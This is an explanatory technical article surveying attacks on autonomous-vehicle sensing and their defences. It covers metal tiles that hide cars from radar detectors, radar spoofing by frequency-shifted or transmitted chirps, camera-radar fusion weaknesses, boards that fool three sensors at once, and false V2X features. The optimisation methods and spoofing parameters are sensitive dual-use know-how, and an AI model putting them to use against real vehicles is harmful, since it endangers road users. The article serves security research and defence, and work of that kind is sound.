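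The researchers used a second simulation for the radio network, in which a fooled car brakes hard and sends emergency messages ten times a second instead of once. Roadside units pass these messages to vehicles within 300 metres, more cars brake, and the channel fills up. Peak age of information, which is how old the latest information from a sender has become just before the next update arrives, rose from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120. At 50 km/h, a car moves 2.4 metres in 170 milliseconds and 4.5 metres in 321, so the position its neighbours have for it would be about two metres more out of date. The size of the effect depends on the simulated message rates, and no one has reproduced it on a road.

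The messages would carry valid signatures, because the car sending them has not been compromised. Shuvo and Hossain discuss tracking over time, agreement among neighbouring vehicles and additional sensors as defences, but test none of them. Radar would be an obvious check, since flat paint does not return the kind of echo a stationary car does.

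## Metal tiles that hide a car from a radar detector

Flat paint returns almost no radar echo, but an attacker who can reach a car can still change the car's echo. *TileMask* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) hid a parked car from a learned radar detector by fixing two small objects with tilted metal surfaces to the car's rear. Most earlier attacks on car radar transmitted false signals to corrupt the measurements, whereas TileMask transmits nothing and targets the neural network that interprets the echoes.

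### From a chirp to a map of the road

Most car radars use frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW) signals, sending out short chirps whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The radar mixes the outgoing and returning signals to produce a much lower-frequency signal at the difference between their frequencies. This difference increases with the distance to the object.

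Suppose the chirp rises by 30 MHz per microsecond and a car stands 20 metres ahead. The signal travels 40 metres there and back and returns after 0.133 microseconds, so the frequencies of the echo and the outgoing signal differ by 4 MHz. A car at 40 metres would give a difference of 8 MHz. If both cars are present, the mixed signal contains both difference frequencies. A Fourier transform separates them, which gives the echo strength at each distance.

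To find an echo's direction, the radar receives it with several antennas in a row. An echo from one side reaches each antenna slightly later than the one before, so its phase (its position in the wave's cycle) shifts by the same amount from each antenna to the next. A second Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts that shift into an angle. The result is a range-azimuth map, a grid of distance against horizontal angle in which each cell holds the strength and phase of the echoes from that place.

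A radar measures speed by comparing the phase of echoes from successive chirps. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) gives 256 as the usual number of chirps in a frame. At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A car approaching at 10 metres per second comes half a millimetre closer in 50 microseconds, which shortens the signal's round trip by a millimetre and shifts the echo's phase by about 92 degrees.

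A car is not a single reflecting point. Zhu and colleagues divide it into many small surfaces, numbered $i$, whose echoes add up to the mixed signal:

$$S(t,k)\approx\sum_i P_i\,\exp\!\Big(-j2\pi\Big(\gamma\,\frac{2d_i}{c}\,t+\frac{k\,\delta_a\cos a_i}{\lambda}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $S(t,k)$ is the signal at antenna $k$ at time $t$, and $P_i$ is the amplitude of the echo from surface $i$, which lies at distance $d_i$. The echo arrives at angle $a_i$ to the row of antennas. The chirp's frequency rises at rate $\gamma$, $c$ is the speed of light, $\delta_a$ is the spacing between neighbouring antennas, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, and $j$ is the imaginary unit. The first term in the inner bracket depends on the surface's distance, and the second depends on its direction.

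Fourier transforms are linear, so the range-azimuth map is also a sum, with one contribution from each surface. An attacker can calculate in advance how changing a single $P_i$ will change the map.

### A threshold or a neural network

Classical processing usually sets its adaptive threshold with a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. In its commonest form, this averages the power in the cells around the one it is testing and reports a detection if

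$$|X|^2>\kappa\,\overline{|X|^2}_{\text{nearby}}$$

where $X$ is the value in the cell and the factor $\kappa$ sets how often noise alone will cause a false alarm. Hunt and colleagues describe this step on a map of distance against speed, but it works the same way on any grid.

RODNet, the detector in most of the TileMask tests, is a convolutional neural network that takes range-azimuth maps from several consecutive moments, so it can also use motion. It outputs candidate objects, each with a location and a confidence for every class, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. CFAR can report a detection from a single strong cell. RODNet has learned the pattern of strong and weak echoes that a car produces, so it can also classify the object as a car, but this classification depends on the pattern.

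### How tilt changes an echo

A flat metal surface reflects radar much as a slightly rough mirror reflects light. Most of the energy leaves in one direction and some spreads around it. Zhu and colleagues model the amplitude that returns to the radar as

$$A_r=\epsilon A_i\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\theta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $A_i$ is the amplitude that the radar transmitted and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of strongest reflection and the direction back to the receiver. The constant $\sigma$ describes how widely the material scatters the wave, and $\epsilon$ depends on its reflectivity and the surface's area. At $\theta=\sigma$, 61% of the greatest possible amplitude returns. At $\theta=2\sigma$ it is about 14%, or less than 2% of the power. Since tilting a mirror turns its reflection by twice the tilt, small tilts have large effects.

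Metal also blocks the wave from reaching anything behind it, so a tile on a car's boot replaces the echo of the panel it covers, and the tile's tilt sets the new $P_i$. With many tiles at different tilts, an attacker can give one patch of the car an echo pattern that no ordinary car has.

### Choosing the tilts and the places

The attacker wants the detector's confidence in the car to be low, using as little metal as possible:

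$$\min_{N,P}\; M(X'_e)+\alpha L_{\text{area}}+\beta L_{\text{pattern}}$$

$N$ is the number of objects, and $P$ stands for their sizes, positions and tilts. $M(X'_e)$ is the confidence that the detector assigns to the car in the altered map for surroundings $e$. $L_{\text{area}}$ is the objects' total area, and $L_{\text{pattern}}$ is their average tilt, which is included because flatter objects are easier to make and hide. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The area term serves as the perturbation budget, but it penalizes larger areas rather than setting a fixed limit.

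Zhu and colleagues simulate the echoes so that they can compute $X'_e$ without the victim's recordings. They simulate the car from a three-dimensional model and the background from laser-scanned street scenes, treating each scanned point as a small reflecting surface. The simulated maps of various targets had an average structural similarity of over 90% to real ones.

Gradient descent can adjust tilts, but not the number of objects, which has to be a whole number. The method therefore alternates between two steps:

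- With the number, sizes and positions fixed, it adjusts the tilts by gradient descent to lower the detector's confidence.
- With the tilts fixed, it scores each tile by how much the confidence would change if its echo went from nothing to the strongest possible. It removes tiles with low scores and regroups the others into fewer, smaller objects.

As with printed patches for cameras, the attacker sums the objective over many simulated distances, angles, speeds and backgrounds, and adds small placement errors. The main attack is white-box because both steps need the detector's gradients.

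The same scores help explain why so little metal can hide a car. The surfaces that matter most to the detector are concentrated in a few areas, usually near the car's strongest reflections. Strong echoes dominate the sum during training, so the network learns to depend on them.

### Forty drives towards a parked car

For the physical test, Zhu and colleagues mounted a common automotive radar board on the front of a Lincoln MKZ and drove it towards a Honda saloon, from 20 metres away to 2 metres. They made ten approaches in each of four places that had not been used in the optimisation, among trees, buildings, passing vehicles and pedestrians. They then repeated all 40 approaches with two objects disguised as an advertisement on the Honda. The objects had a total area of 0.06 square metres, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper.

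Without the objects, RODNet detected the Honda in 95% of 2,243 frames. With them, it detected the car in 7% of 2,316 frames, giving the attack a success rate of 93%. That rate ranged from 91 to 96% across the four places. The detector missed the car in every frame beyond 8 metres and in 80% of frames within 8 metres. In 200 simulated street scenes, the attack's success rate was 92%.

Several simpler attacks hid the car much less often than TileMask. Two metal-covered boards at random angles hid it in 7% of frames, barely more than the detector missed without an attack. Optimising the boards' sizes, positions and angles raised this to 30%, but the boards had almost twice TileMask's area. Searching for tiles in a single step, instead of alternating, hid the car in 43% of frames. Most of the effect therefore comes from the pattern across the tiles, and deflecting energy away from the radar is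 not enough on its own.

The attack also worked on a person who carried a similar pair of objects in a backpack, cutting RODNet's detection rate from 89% to 5%. The objects made for the Honda hid a Nissan saloon in 88% of frames, but in simulation they hid an SUV in only 38%, because its shape produces different echoes. Zhu and colleagues also designed new objects for three other detectors, with success rates of 85 to 95%. In a transfer attack, the objects designed for RODNet had success rates of 72%, 65% and 50% against the same three detectors.

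The 93% is a rate per frame, not per drive. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly 12 metres to stop even under hard braking, so a first detection at 8 metres would come too late. But the recordings started at 20 metres, 1.4 seconds away at that speed, and a production radar would normally have detected the parked car well before then. The experiment does not show whether the tiles work at longer distances or whether a tracker would drop a car it was already following, and it did not test the attack's effect on a vehicle's braking.

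### Tags, reflectors and transmitters

Other attacks change the radar's measurements, whatever software processes them. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses passive objects, in this case tags that absorb the radar wave, reflect it strongly or let through only one polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates). An absorbing tag can hide an obstacle, and a reflecting one can create a false object. As in TileMask, a simulator optimises the design, but the aim is to make the radar measure the wrong distance, angle or speed rather than to make a network produce the wrong output. The attacker needs to know the radar's frequency and bandwidth, but not how its measurement algorithm works.

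Active spoofing is more flexible. The attacker can receive a chirp and send back a copy after a chosen delay, which makes a false object, or ghost, appear to the radar, but a timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the ghost by 3 metres. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, forged distance and speed together so that the ghost moved as a real vehicle would, but they connected the attacker and victim by cable. Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, attacked real automotive radars wirelessly at 76 to 78 GHz. They added moving ghosts at chosen angles and used shaped noise to remove real objects.

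In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues avoid the timing problem by sending the radar's own signal back with a slight shift in frequency. An FMCW radar calculates distance from frequency, so a shift of $\Delta f$ moves the ghost by $c\,\Delta f/2\gamma$. For one of the radar settings they tested, a shift of about 200 kHz moves it 30 metres. The shift also changes the phase from chirp to chirp, which the radar measures as speed. Another 320 Hz adds 2 metres per second to the apparent speed but moves the ghost by only 5 centimetres, so the attacker can use large shifts to set the distance and small ones to adjust the speed.

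MadRadar, the attack by Hunt and colleagues, works out the victim's chirp settings by listening to six frames, then transmits its own chirps. To add a car, it imitates an echo. To remove one, it sends chirps with almost the same slope as the victim's, which spread energy over the cells around the real car. For example, if the car's cell has 20 times the background power and the threshold is 10 times the local average, the radar detects the car. If the attack triples the power nearby, the threshold rises to 30 times the background and the car drops out, even though its echo is as strong as before. Adding and removing a car at once makes the car appear to move. The researchers' *moving case studies* page shows this from a moving platform, with a removal attack centred at 75 metres and a fake car starting at 100 metres.

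| Attack | Equipment | Radar in the main test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileMask | Tilted metal on the target | 77 GHz, neural detector | Car hidden in 93% of frames |
| MetaWave | Absorbing, reflecting or polarising tags | 24 GHz, classical measurement | Distance wrong in 97% of trials, angle in 96%, speed in 91% |
| mmSpoof | Electronic reflector | 24 GHz, classical measurement | Median error of 1.8% in the ghost's distance and 2.7% in its speed |
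| MadRadar | Transmitter | Simulation and a radio prototype | Over 95% of attacks successful |

The percentages measure different things. Vennam and colleagues call their result a 98% success rate, but that figure measures how close the ghost came to its intended distance, not how many attempts worked. MetaWave counts any speed error above 0.19 metres per second (less than 1 km/h) as a success. Its average distance error was 1.3 metres, with the obstacle normally 4 metres from the radar. That could matter to a parking system, but it is weak evidence of what would happen on a motorway.

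Frequency also limits the comparison. Newer car radars work at 76 to 81 GHz, while MetaWave and mmSpoof were demonstrated at 24 GHz. Zhu and colleagues point out that the absorbing material in MetaWave is specified only for 18 to 40 GHz. The reflecting tag should be less limited, since metal foil reflects a much wider range of frequencies.

### Does spoofing fool a neural detector?

Zhu and colleagues argue that a false signal that corrupts the raw measurements will not fool the neural detector that processes them. Their evidence is a single baseline, an earlier spoofing method that hides a car by placing a stronger ghost elsewhere. When they added its signal to recorded data, RODNet missed the car in 15% of frames. Classical software that picks the strongest reflection in an area would report the ghost and miss the car, but RODNet's input still contained the real car's pattern.

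That supports a narrower claim than the one they make. The test covered only one method of hiding a car. It did not measure how often the network classifies a ghost as a car, the error that would cause needless braking. It also did not cover the later removal method in MadRadar, which changes many cells around the target. Vennam and colleagues give the broader claim some independent support by conceding that high-resolution radar combined with advanced perception software could recognise their ghosts as false, though they still expect the attack to degrade the system.

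The radar map is a sum of received signals, so a transmitter can add its own. In principle, an attacker who controlled many false echoes precisely enough could reproduce the pattern of a whole car, and the network would have no basis for rejecting it. Current spoofers mostly produce a pattern closer to a point.

TileMask may fail against radars without a neural detector, because the tiles cover a small part of the car, some of them reflect strongly, and CFAR needs only one cell above its threshold to register a detection. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. Most production radars still use CFAR-type processing, so TileMask matters mainly for designs that carmakers may adopt.

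For those older designs, there is stronger evidence that active spoofing is a threat. In *Who Is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) spoofed the radar on a test car in a car park and passed its detections to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. A fake obstacle 27 metres ahead led Apollo to choose emergency braking in a scenario at 50 km/h. Two transmitters together made a real obstacle appear 6 degrees away from its true position, enough to put it outside the car's lane. For safety, a driver carried out Apollo's decisions at about 10 mph.

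### Defences against false signals and real reflections

Sun and colleagues tested a challenge-response scheme in which the radar varies its chirps at random and checks whether the echoes match. In one version, each radar chirp started at a random phase while the attacker's chirps kept a fixed phase, and the ghost spread across the map without a distinct peak. Randomising the starting frequency also stopped the ghost from registering.

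Randomising the chirps works against an attacker who has to predict the next one, but the mmSpoof reflector returns each chirp as it arrives, including its random phase. MadRadar can cope with basic randomisation if the settings last long enough for it to measure them. Changing the slope with every chirp should stop both attacks. With a constant shift of 200 kHz, a slope of 1 MHz per microsecond would displace the ghost by 30 metres, and a slope of 1.2 by only 25, so the false echoes would no longer line up. Vennam and colleagues accept that this would defeat their attack, but warn that it would make the radar's processing much more complex.

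Another approach is to recognise the attacker's hardware. Sun and colleagues trained a one-class classifier, which learns only what normal data look like, on statistical features of 3,000 clean signals. It detected spoofing with 98.9% accuracy. The test set they describe consists of 3,000 spoofed signals, so the figure does not measure how often the classifier would raise false alarms in normal driving. The radar processes many frames a second, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt the driver constantly.

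A radar can also check whether a detection is physically plausible. An object's distance should change at the rate its measured speed implies, but the attack by Komissarov and Wool satisfies that rule. An object's echo should also grow stronger as the object approaches. Moving a ghost from 35 to 15 metres requires about 15 decibels more power, and the mmSpoof hardware can adjust each of its two antenna arrays by more than 30 decibels.

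A single mmSpoof device can change a ghost's distance and speed but not its angle, so it cannot move a car from the next lane into the victim's lane. *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* (Kapoor, Vora and Kang, 2018) proposes detecting spoofing by extending the way a radar with several antennas forms beams in different directions. A second radar on another band would also help, since a ghost made for 24 GHz would not appear at 77 GHz.

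These checks are unlikely to catch TileMask, because its tiles return the radar's own chirp from a real object, with the correct timing, phase and direction. The defence has to be in the detector. Zhu and colleagues retrained RODNet with simulated cars, randomly varying the echoes from their most important surfaces and penalising the network for depending on those surfaces more than on the rest. In digital tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 34%, and the rate for three other detectors fell to between 30% and 46%. Zhu and colleagues still consider 34% dangerous. They don't report the retrained models' detection rates without an attack, so the effect on ordinary accuracy is unknown.

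Running CFAR alongside the network would add little computation. If CFAR detected a strong, persistent reflection on the road ahead where the network reported nothing, that would at least be suspicious. But radar also picks up strong reflections from kerbs, trees and parked cars, and the network is there partly to tell these reflections apart. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest adding a camera or another sensor, but warn that an attacker could try to fool all the sensors together.

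### Programmable surfaces and detectors that use points

TileMask's tiles have fixed tilts, but a programmable metasurface can change its echo from moment to moment. It is a panel of small elements that electronics switch between different ways of reflecting a radio wave. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used one to replay events that were not happening, such as a person walking through an empty room.

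The attack targeted Wi-Fi sensing, which infers movement from changes in the signal between two devices. Each element of the panel had two settings, so $L$ elements gave $2^L$ configurations, far too many to try. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a configuration would change the received signal, then used gradient descent to find a sequence of configurations that reproduced a real recording. In one test, the attacker could not observe the victim's receiver and calibrated the panel with a separate antenna. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings still assigned 58% of the fakes to the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance.

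Kortz and colleagues distinguish this from an adversarial example, because the metasurface reproduces the measurement that a different event would have caused. The result makes it less likely that better networks alone will solve spoofing. It does not carry over directly to cars, because the attack assumes an otherwise static room and a panel calibrated for its layout, while a moving car constantly changes the geometry. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes a protective use of the same technology, a metasurface called MetaHeart that returns a fabricated heartbeat to a radar secretly monitoring someone.

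Radar detectors have also changed since TileMask. *Robust 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Perception in Adversarial Environments* (Liu, 2026) detects objects from radar point clouds alone, without the dense maps that RODNet uses. This suits the sparse output of production radars and needs less computation. "Adversarial" in the title refers to harsh or enclosed surroundings, not to an attacker.

How well TileMask would work against such a detector is unknown. The threshold would remove many of the small changes that the tiles cause, because it discards weak cells before the data reaches the network. But a car may produce only a handful of points, so losing a few could matter more than a distorted pattern in a dense map. An attacker would also need a new optimisation method, because a small change in tilt usually leaves the set of points unchanged and otherwise abruptly adds or removes a point, which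 provides little useful gradient for gradient descent.

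## Attacks on models that combine camera and radar

Researchers who publish an attack on one sensor often recommend adding another, because a camera should still detect a car that metal tiles hide from the radar, and the radar should still pick up an echo when a printed pattern fools the camera. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Sixteen proposed defences that rely on combining sensors, often without evidence that the defences would stop the attack in question. Only seven of the 48 attacked a system that combined sensors.

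### What a second sensor needs in order to help

The argument holds only if the sensors fail independently, each has enough influence on the result, and the software has a good rule for when they disagree.

Suppose an attack hides a car from the camera in 90% of frames, while the radar, which is not under attack, misses it in 5%. If the failures are independent and the software reports a car whenever either sensor detects one, the software misses the car in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% of frames. If the software requires both sensors to agree, it misses the car in 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 90.5%. The two results swap if the attack instead makes the camera report a false car in 90% of frames and the radar independently reports one in 5%. With two sensors, a rule that protects well against hiding therefore protects poorly against false objects.

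Many models have no explicit rule for how far to rely on each sensor, because they merge camera and radar data before they detect anything. In early fusion, the model receives raw or lightly processed data from both sensors together, for example with radar distances as an extra channel beside an image's three colour channels. In middle fusion, separate networks first turn each sensor's data into feature maps, which the model then merges. Late fusion keeps the two sensors' data separate until near the output, then combines high-level features or finished detections. Engineers can write the rule themselves only if the model combines finished detections. Otherwise, the network learns how to weigh the sensors from training data in which neither is normally under attack.

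If a model relies much more on one sensor than the other, the second sensor can be useless against an attack on the first. For example, a model might weight camera confidence at 0.8 and radar confidence at 0.2, and report a car when the combined score exceeds 0.5. With a camera confidence of 0.9 and a radar confidence of 1.0, the score is 0.92. An attack that cuts the camera's confidence to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.44, so the model misses the car even though the radar's confidence is still 1.0. If an attack instead cuts the radar's confidence to zero, the score is 0.72 and the model still reports the car.

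### Five models under camera and radar attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance on nuScenes, a public collection of synchronised camera, radar and LiDAR recordings from real drives. They tested five published models. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in three dimensions, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the image. DORN uses late fusion, and the other four merge the sensor data at an intermediate stage. The researchers did not test early fusion because they found no such model with public code.

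Each perturbation altered only one sensor's data. The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. An attacker can cause motion blur by aiming sound at a camera's stabiliser. The three radar perturbations gave points the wrong distance, deleted points or added false ones.

The table shows results at the strongest settings. It gives mAP for the detectors (higher is better) and average depth error for Cam&mmWave (lower is better). The detectors' clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

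| Perturbation | CRN | RADIANT | Cam&mmWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | 47.3% → 35.3% | 36.3% → 27.2% | 2.04 → 10.53 m |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 47.3% → 35.4% | 36.3% → 27.2% | 2.04 → 10.42 m |
| Camera: extra lens | 47.3% → 36.6% | 36.3% → 27.0% | 2.04 → 7.74 m |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 57.5% → 53.0% | 38.0% → 36.5% | 2.04 → 2.31 m |
| Radar: 70% of points deleted | 57.5% → 55.9% | 38.0% → 37.0% | 2.04 → 2.09 m |
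| Radar: 50% false points added | 57.5% → 53.7% | 38.0% → 37.2% | 2.04 → 2.07 m |

Strong blur cut the detectors' scores by about a quarter and multiplied Cam&mmWave's error by five. Cam&mmWave was the most fragile model. Even the mildest vertical motion blur raised its error by 251%, while the same blur raised RC-PDA's error by at most 48%. No radar perturbation cut a detector's score by more than 8% or raised a depth model's error by more than 21%.

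The camera results for the detectors may understate the damage, because the researchers altered only images from the front camera and nuScenes vehicles have six cameras. Under nearly every strong camera perturbation, both detectors levelled off at about three-quarters of their clean score, as expected if they lost almost everything in the front view but still detected objects in the other views.

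### Why the radar attacks did so little

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models use radar. Images are dense, while the radar data in nuScenes consist of scattered points. The detectors generally propose objects from the image first and keep only radar points that match a proposal. Learned weights then reduce the influence of doubtful points. The depth models use radar distances more directly, and wrong distances affected them more than they affected the detectors. But false points lowered the score of CRN, a detector, by 7% and raised no depth model's error by more than 3%.

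The filtering that blocks false radar points also prevents the radar from serving as a backup. If the camera network proposes no car, the model discards a correct radar echo because it has no proposal to match. Both detectors lost only about 3% of their score when 70% of the radar points disappeared, so they cannot have depended much on those points.

The radar perturbations were also fairly crude. They altered a set percentage of the points in a whole scene, and the scores are averages over all objects. TileMask, by contrast, removed the echo of one chosen car. The researchers simulated all the perturbations on recordings. They didn't try to cause a particular wrong answer or use the target model's gradients, so a determined attacker could do more damage with either sensor. They also never altered the data from both sensors together.

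Experiments on models that combine cameras and LiDAR show how much optimisation can strengthen an attack. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) optimised a patch on a target object against each of six fusion models, without altering the LiDAR data. The models' average confidence in the object fell from 0.73 to 0.16. A patch on the road beside the objects worked against only two of the six, so where a model is vulnerable depends on its design.

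Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, built a detector with three inputs: a colour image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map from stereo cameras. Small optimised changes to the image cut the detector's average precision for cars from 93.5% to 14.3%, and equally small changes to the LiDAR map cut it to 1.6%, even though the other two inputs were unchanged each time. The LiDAR map was no safer than the image once the attacker could optimise against it. The same could be true of radar in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

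### One object that fools three sensors

A year after TileMask, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single attack can make camera, LiDAR and radar fail together. The attack hid a car from all three with pieces of cardboard covered in metal foil and a printed colour patch. The patch misleads the camera detector, the foil deflects the radar wave, and the board adds some LiDAR points and blocks others.

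The attacker chooses the number of boards $N$ and their positions, sizes, tilts and colours to minimise

$$M_{\text{camera}}+M_{\text{LiDAR}}+M_{\text{radar}}+\alpha N+\beta L_{\text{area}}$$

Each $M$ is one sensor's confidence in the target car. This system's radar used a CFAR threshold, so $M_{\text{radar}}$ measures how far the car's echo exceeds the threshold. The last two terms penalise the number and total area of the boards, much as in TileMask.

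The LiDAR result depends mainly on where the boards are, but the LiDAR software sorts points into cells, which rules out gradient descent for the LiDAR part of the attack. The method therefore starts with an evolutionary search for positions that fool the LiDAR and also cover areas important to the camera and radar. It then fixes the positions, adjusts the boards' colours and tilts, trims the parts that contribute little, and repeats the last two steps, much as TileMask does. Like TileMask, the attack is white-box but needs no recordings from the victim's car.

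In the main test, two drones held two boards behind a Honda saloon while a test car approached from 30 metres to 5. The boards had a total area of about 0.25 square metres, four times that of the TileMask objects. The LiDAR, camera and radar detected the Honda in 97%, 99% and 100% of 343 frames without the boards, and in 4%, 7% and 0% of 351 frames with them. Even though the researchers counted the Honda as detected if any sensor found it, the attack hid it in 90% of frames. It was hidden in every frame beyond 15 metres but detected in 24% of frames in the last 5 metres of the approach.

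Zhu and colleagues fed these results into the planning software of Baidu Apollo. The simulated car hit the Honda in both scenes, whereas without the attack it stopped 8 metres short. The attack also works without drones. With one board disguised as an advertisement and the other as part of a roof sign, each sensor detected the target car in at most 6% of frames.

TileMask left open whether foil can hide a car from a conventional radar as well as from a neural network. The radar result indicates that it can, at least with boards of this size. However, the attacker knew the whole system, and the physical tests covered only a few scenes at no more than 20 mph. The camera and LiDAR detectors dated from 2018 and 2019.

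The same study contains good evidence that redundancy can work. On recorded scenes with simulated radar, an earlier attack that put a 3D-printed object on a car's roof cut camera detection to 1% and LiDAR detection to 51%. The radar still detected every car, so under the any-sensor rule the attack never succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the boards' colours, tilts and positions separately to estimate each sensor's influence on several fusion models. The camera accounted for 77% of the influence in CRFNet, 31% in LFusion and 1% in RRPN, and the radar for the rest. RRPN uses radar detections to select which parts of the image to examine, so it depends on radar much as the 2026 detectors depend on the camera. Boards designed for each model cut detection from 100% to 4% or less. The 2026 finding that camera attacks cause most of the damage therefore applies to the models tested, but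 an attacker facing RRPN would do better to target the radar.

### Making the sensors check each other

Zhou and colleagues propose a model that continuously estimates each sensor's reliability, compares the sensors, adjusts their weights and falls back on one if the other becomes unusable. They have not tested this design.

A reliability estimate alone is weak protection, since a model can be confidently wrong about an attacked image. The comparison is meant to catch such cases. For a point that the camera places at distance $d^c$ and the radar at $d^r$, with estimated uncertainties $\sigma^c$ and $\sigma^r$, they suggest

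$$e=\frac{|d^c-d^r|}{\sigma^c+\sigma^r+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the camera puts a car at 40 metres, give or take 3, and the radar puts it at 20, give or take 0.5, then $e$ is 5.7 and the conflict is clear. An attacker who also raises the camera's uncertainty to 15 metres brings $e$ down to 1.3. The reliability estimate would then have to catch the attack by giving the camera less weight, so the two checks need each other.

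When two sensors disagree, the conflict alone does not show which one is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from previous frames and checking which sensor differs from the prediction. This could expose an attack that makes a car disappear as it approaches. Like AdROD's check for vanishing signs, it would do little to detect a car that was hidden from the start.

With three inputs, a model can look for the odd one out, and Yang and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the defence. They trained a small network to estimate the probability $o_i$ that input $i$ had been altered. The model then computes

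$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o_i\,e_i$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs. Each of the first $k$ terms $e_i$ merges every input except $i$, and the last merges them all, weighted by the probability that nothing has been altered. If the image looks inconsistent with both depth maps, the version without the image dominates.

Under attack, average precision for cars was 85.1% when the attacker altered the image, 87.8% for the LiDAR map and 89.8% for the stereo map. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 93.5% to 90.6%. A model that learned its weights without the odd-one-out check scored 57.2%, 46.5% and 41.6% on the same attacks, in the same order, even though it had also trained on attacked data. Adaptive weighting can therefore withstand an informed attacker, but its robustness depends heavily on how the weights are chosen.

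The test did not include radar, and the attacker could make only digital changes to a single input. In a real car, a sticker would appear in both the colour image and the stereo images. The two camera-based inputs might then agree, and the check could reject the LiDAR, the only correct input.

An attacker who can make several sensors agree on something false can pass a consistency check between them. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes comparing V2X messages with the car's own sensors, and acknowledges that an attacker who manipulates both could pass the check. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated such an attack on a model that combines camera and LiDAR. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points at the same place in the LiDAR data. The model accepted the false object in 342 of 400 scenes.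 They did not build the lasers that would produce these signals, so the result does not show whether anyone could produce them on the road.

Attackers can also use timing to get past the checks. Software has to allow for small differences in when sensors record. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that shifting timestamps within this tolerance would create no obvious conflict for a consistency check such as PhyScout to detect.

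As with TileMask, Zhu and colleagues retrained the detectors to depend less on the places where the attack does most damage. This cut the attack's success rate on recorded scenes from 94% to 50%. They do not say whether they redesigned the boards for the retrained models, so an attacker who knows about the defence may succeed more than 50% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues propose switching to a mainly radar-based model when the camera becomes unreliable. That model would have to find cars without image proposals, which the 2026 detectors generally need. An attacker could also blur the camera to trigger the switch, then attack only the radar. Slowing the car whenever it loses a sensor would reduce the danger, but anyone able to blur a camera could then hold up traffic.

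## False features sent by another vehicle

Another vehicle can supply a view that a car's own camera and radar lack. At the town junction, a van coming from the left may have a clear line of sight to the pedestrian behind the parked lorry. The approaching car then has to act on measurements that it cannot repeat with its own sensors.

### From one car's sensors to another car's detections

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, set out the usual pipeline for sharing features. Each vehicle encodes its camera image or LiDAR scan as a feature map, in their system a top-down grid of 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers in each. It transmits the map by radio. The receiver aligns every incoming map with its own position and heading, fuses the maps into one, and decodes the result into a list of objects. For receiver $i$, the detections are

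$$Y_i=D\Big(A\big(F_i,\{\Gamma_{j\to i}(F_j)\}_{j\neq i}\big)\Big),\qquad F_j=E(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is what vehicle $j$ measured, $E$ is the encoder, $\Gamma_{j\to i}$ stands for transmission and alignment, $A$ is the fusion rule and $D$ is the decoder. Alignment has to be precise. If the receiver has the sender's heading wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres from the sender ends up almost 90 centimetres from its true place. Most of the experiments below used LiDAR scans, and most of the scans came from driving simulators.

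The radio link can hardly carry raw sensor data. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, put one LiDAR scan at about 4 megabytes. At ten scans a second, a single sender would need 320 megabits per second on a V2X channel that is perhaps 20 MHz wide and shared by many vehicles. Finished detections are easy to send, but they leave out any object too faint for either vehicle to detect alone, even if their combined features would have been enough to detect it. The survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026) describes feature sharing as the dominant compromise, although feature maps also reveal part of the recorded scene.

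The difficulty of the attack also depends on what the vehicles share. If they share detections, a malicious sender only has to add a false box to its list. If they share raw data, it has to invent laser points that look physically plausible. If they share features, its false features must still affect the result after fusion and decoding, even though the honest vehicles' features counteract them.

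### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a number that a vehicle computes from a message and a secret key. With the matching public key, a receiver can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message, so the check fails if someone alters the message in transit. But an attacker who controls the sender's software can change the feature map before the vehicle signs it, and the signature will still be valid.

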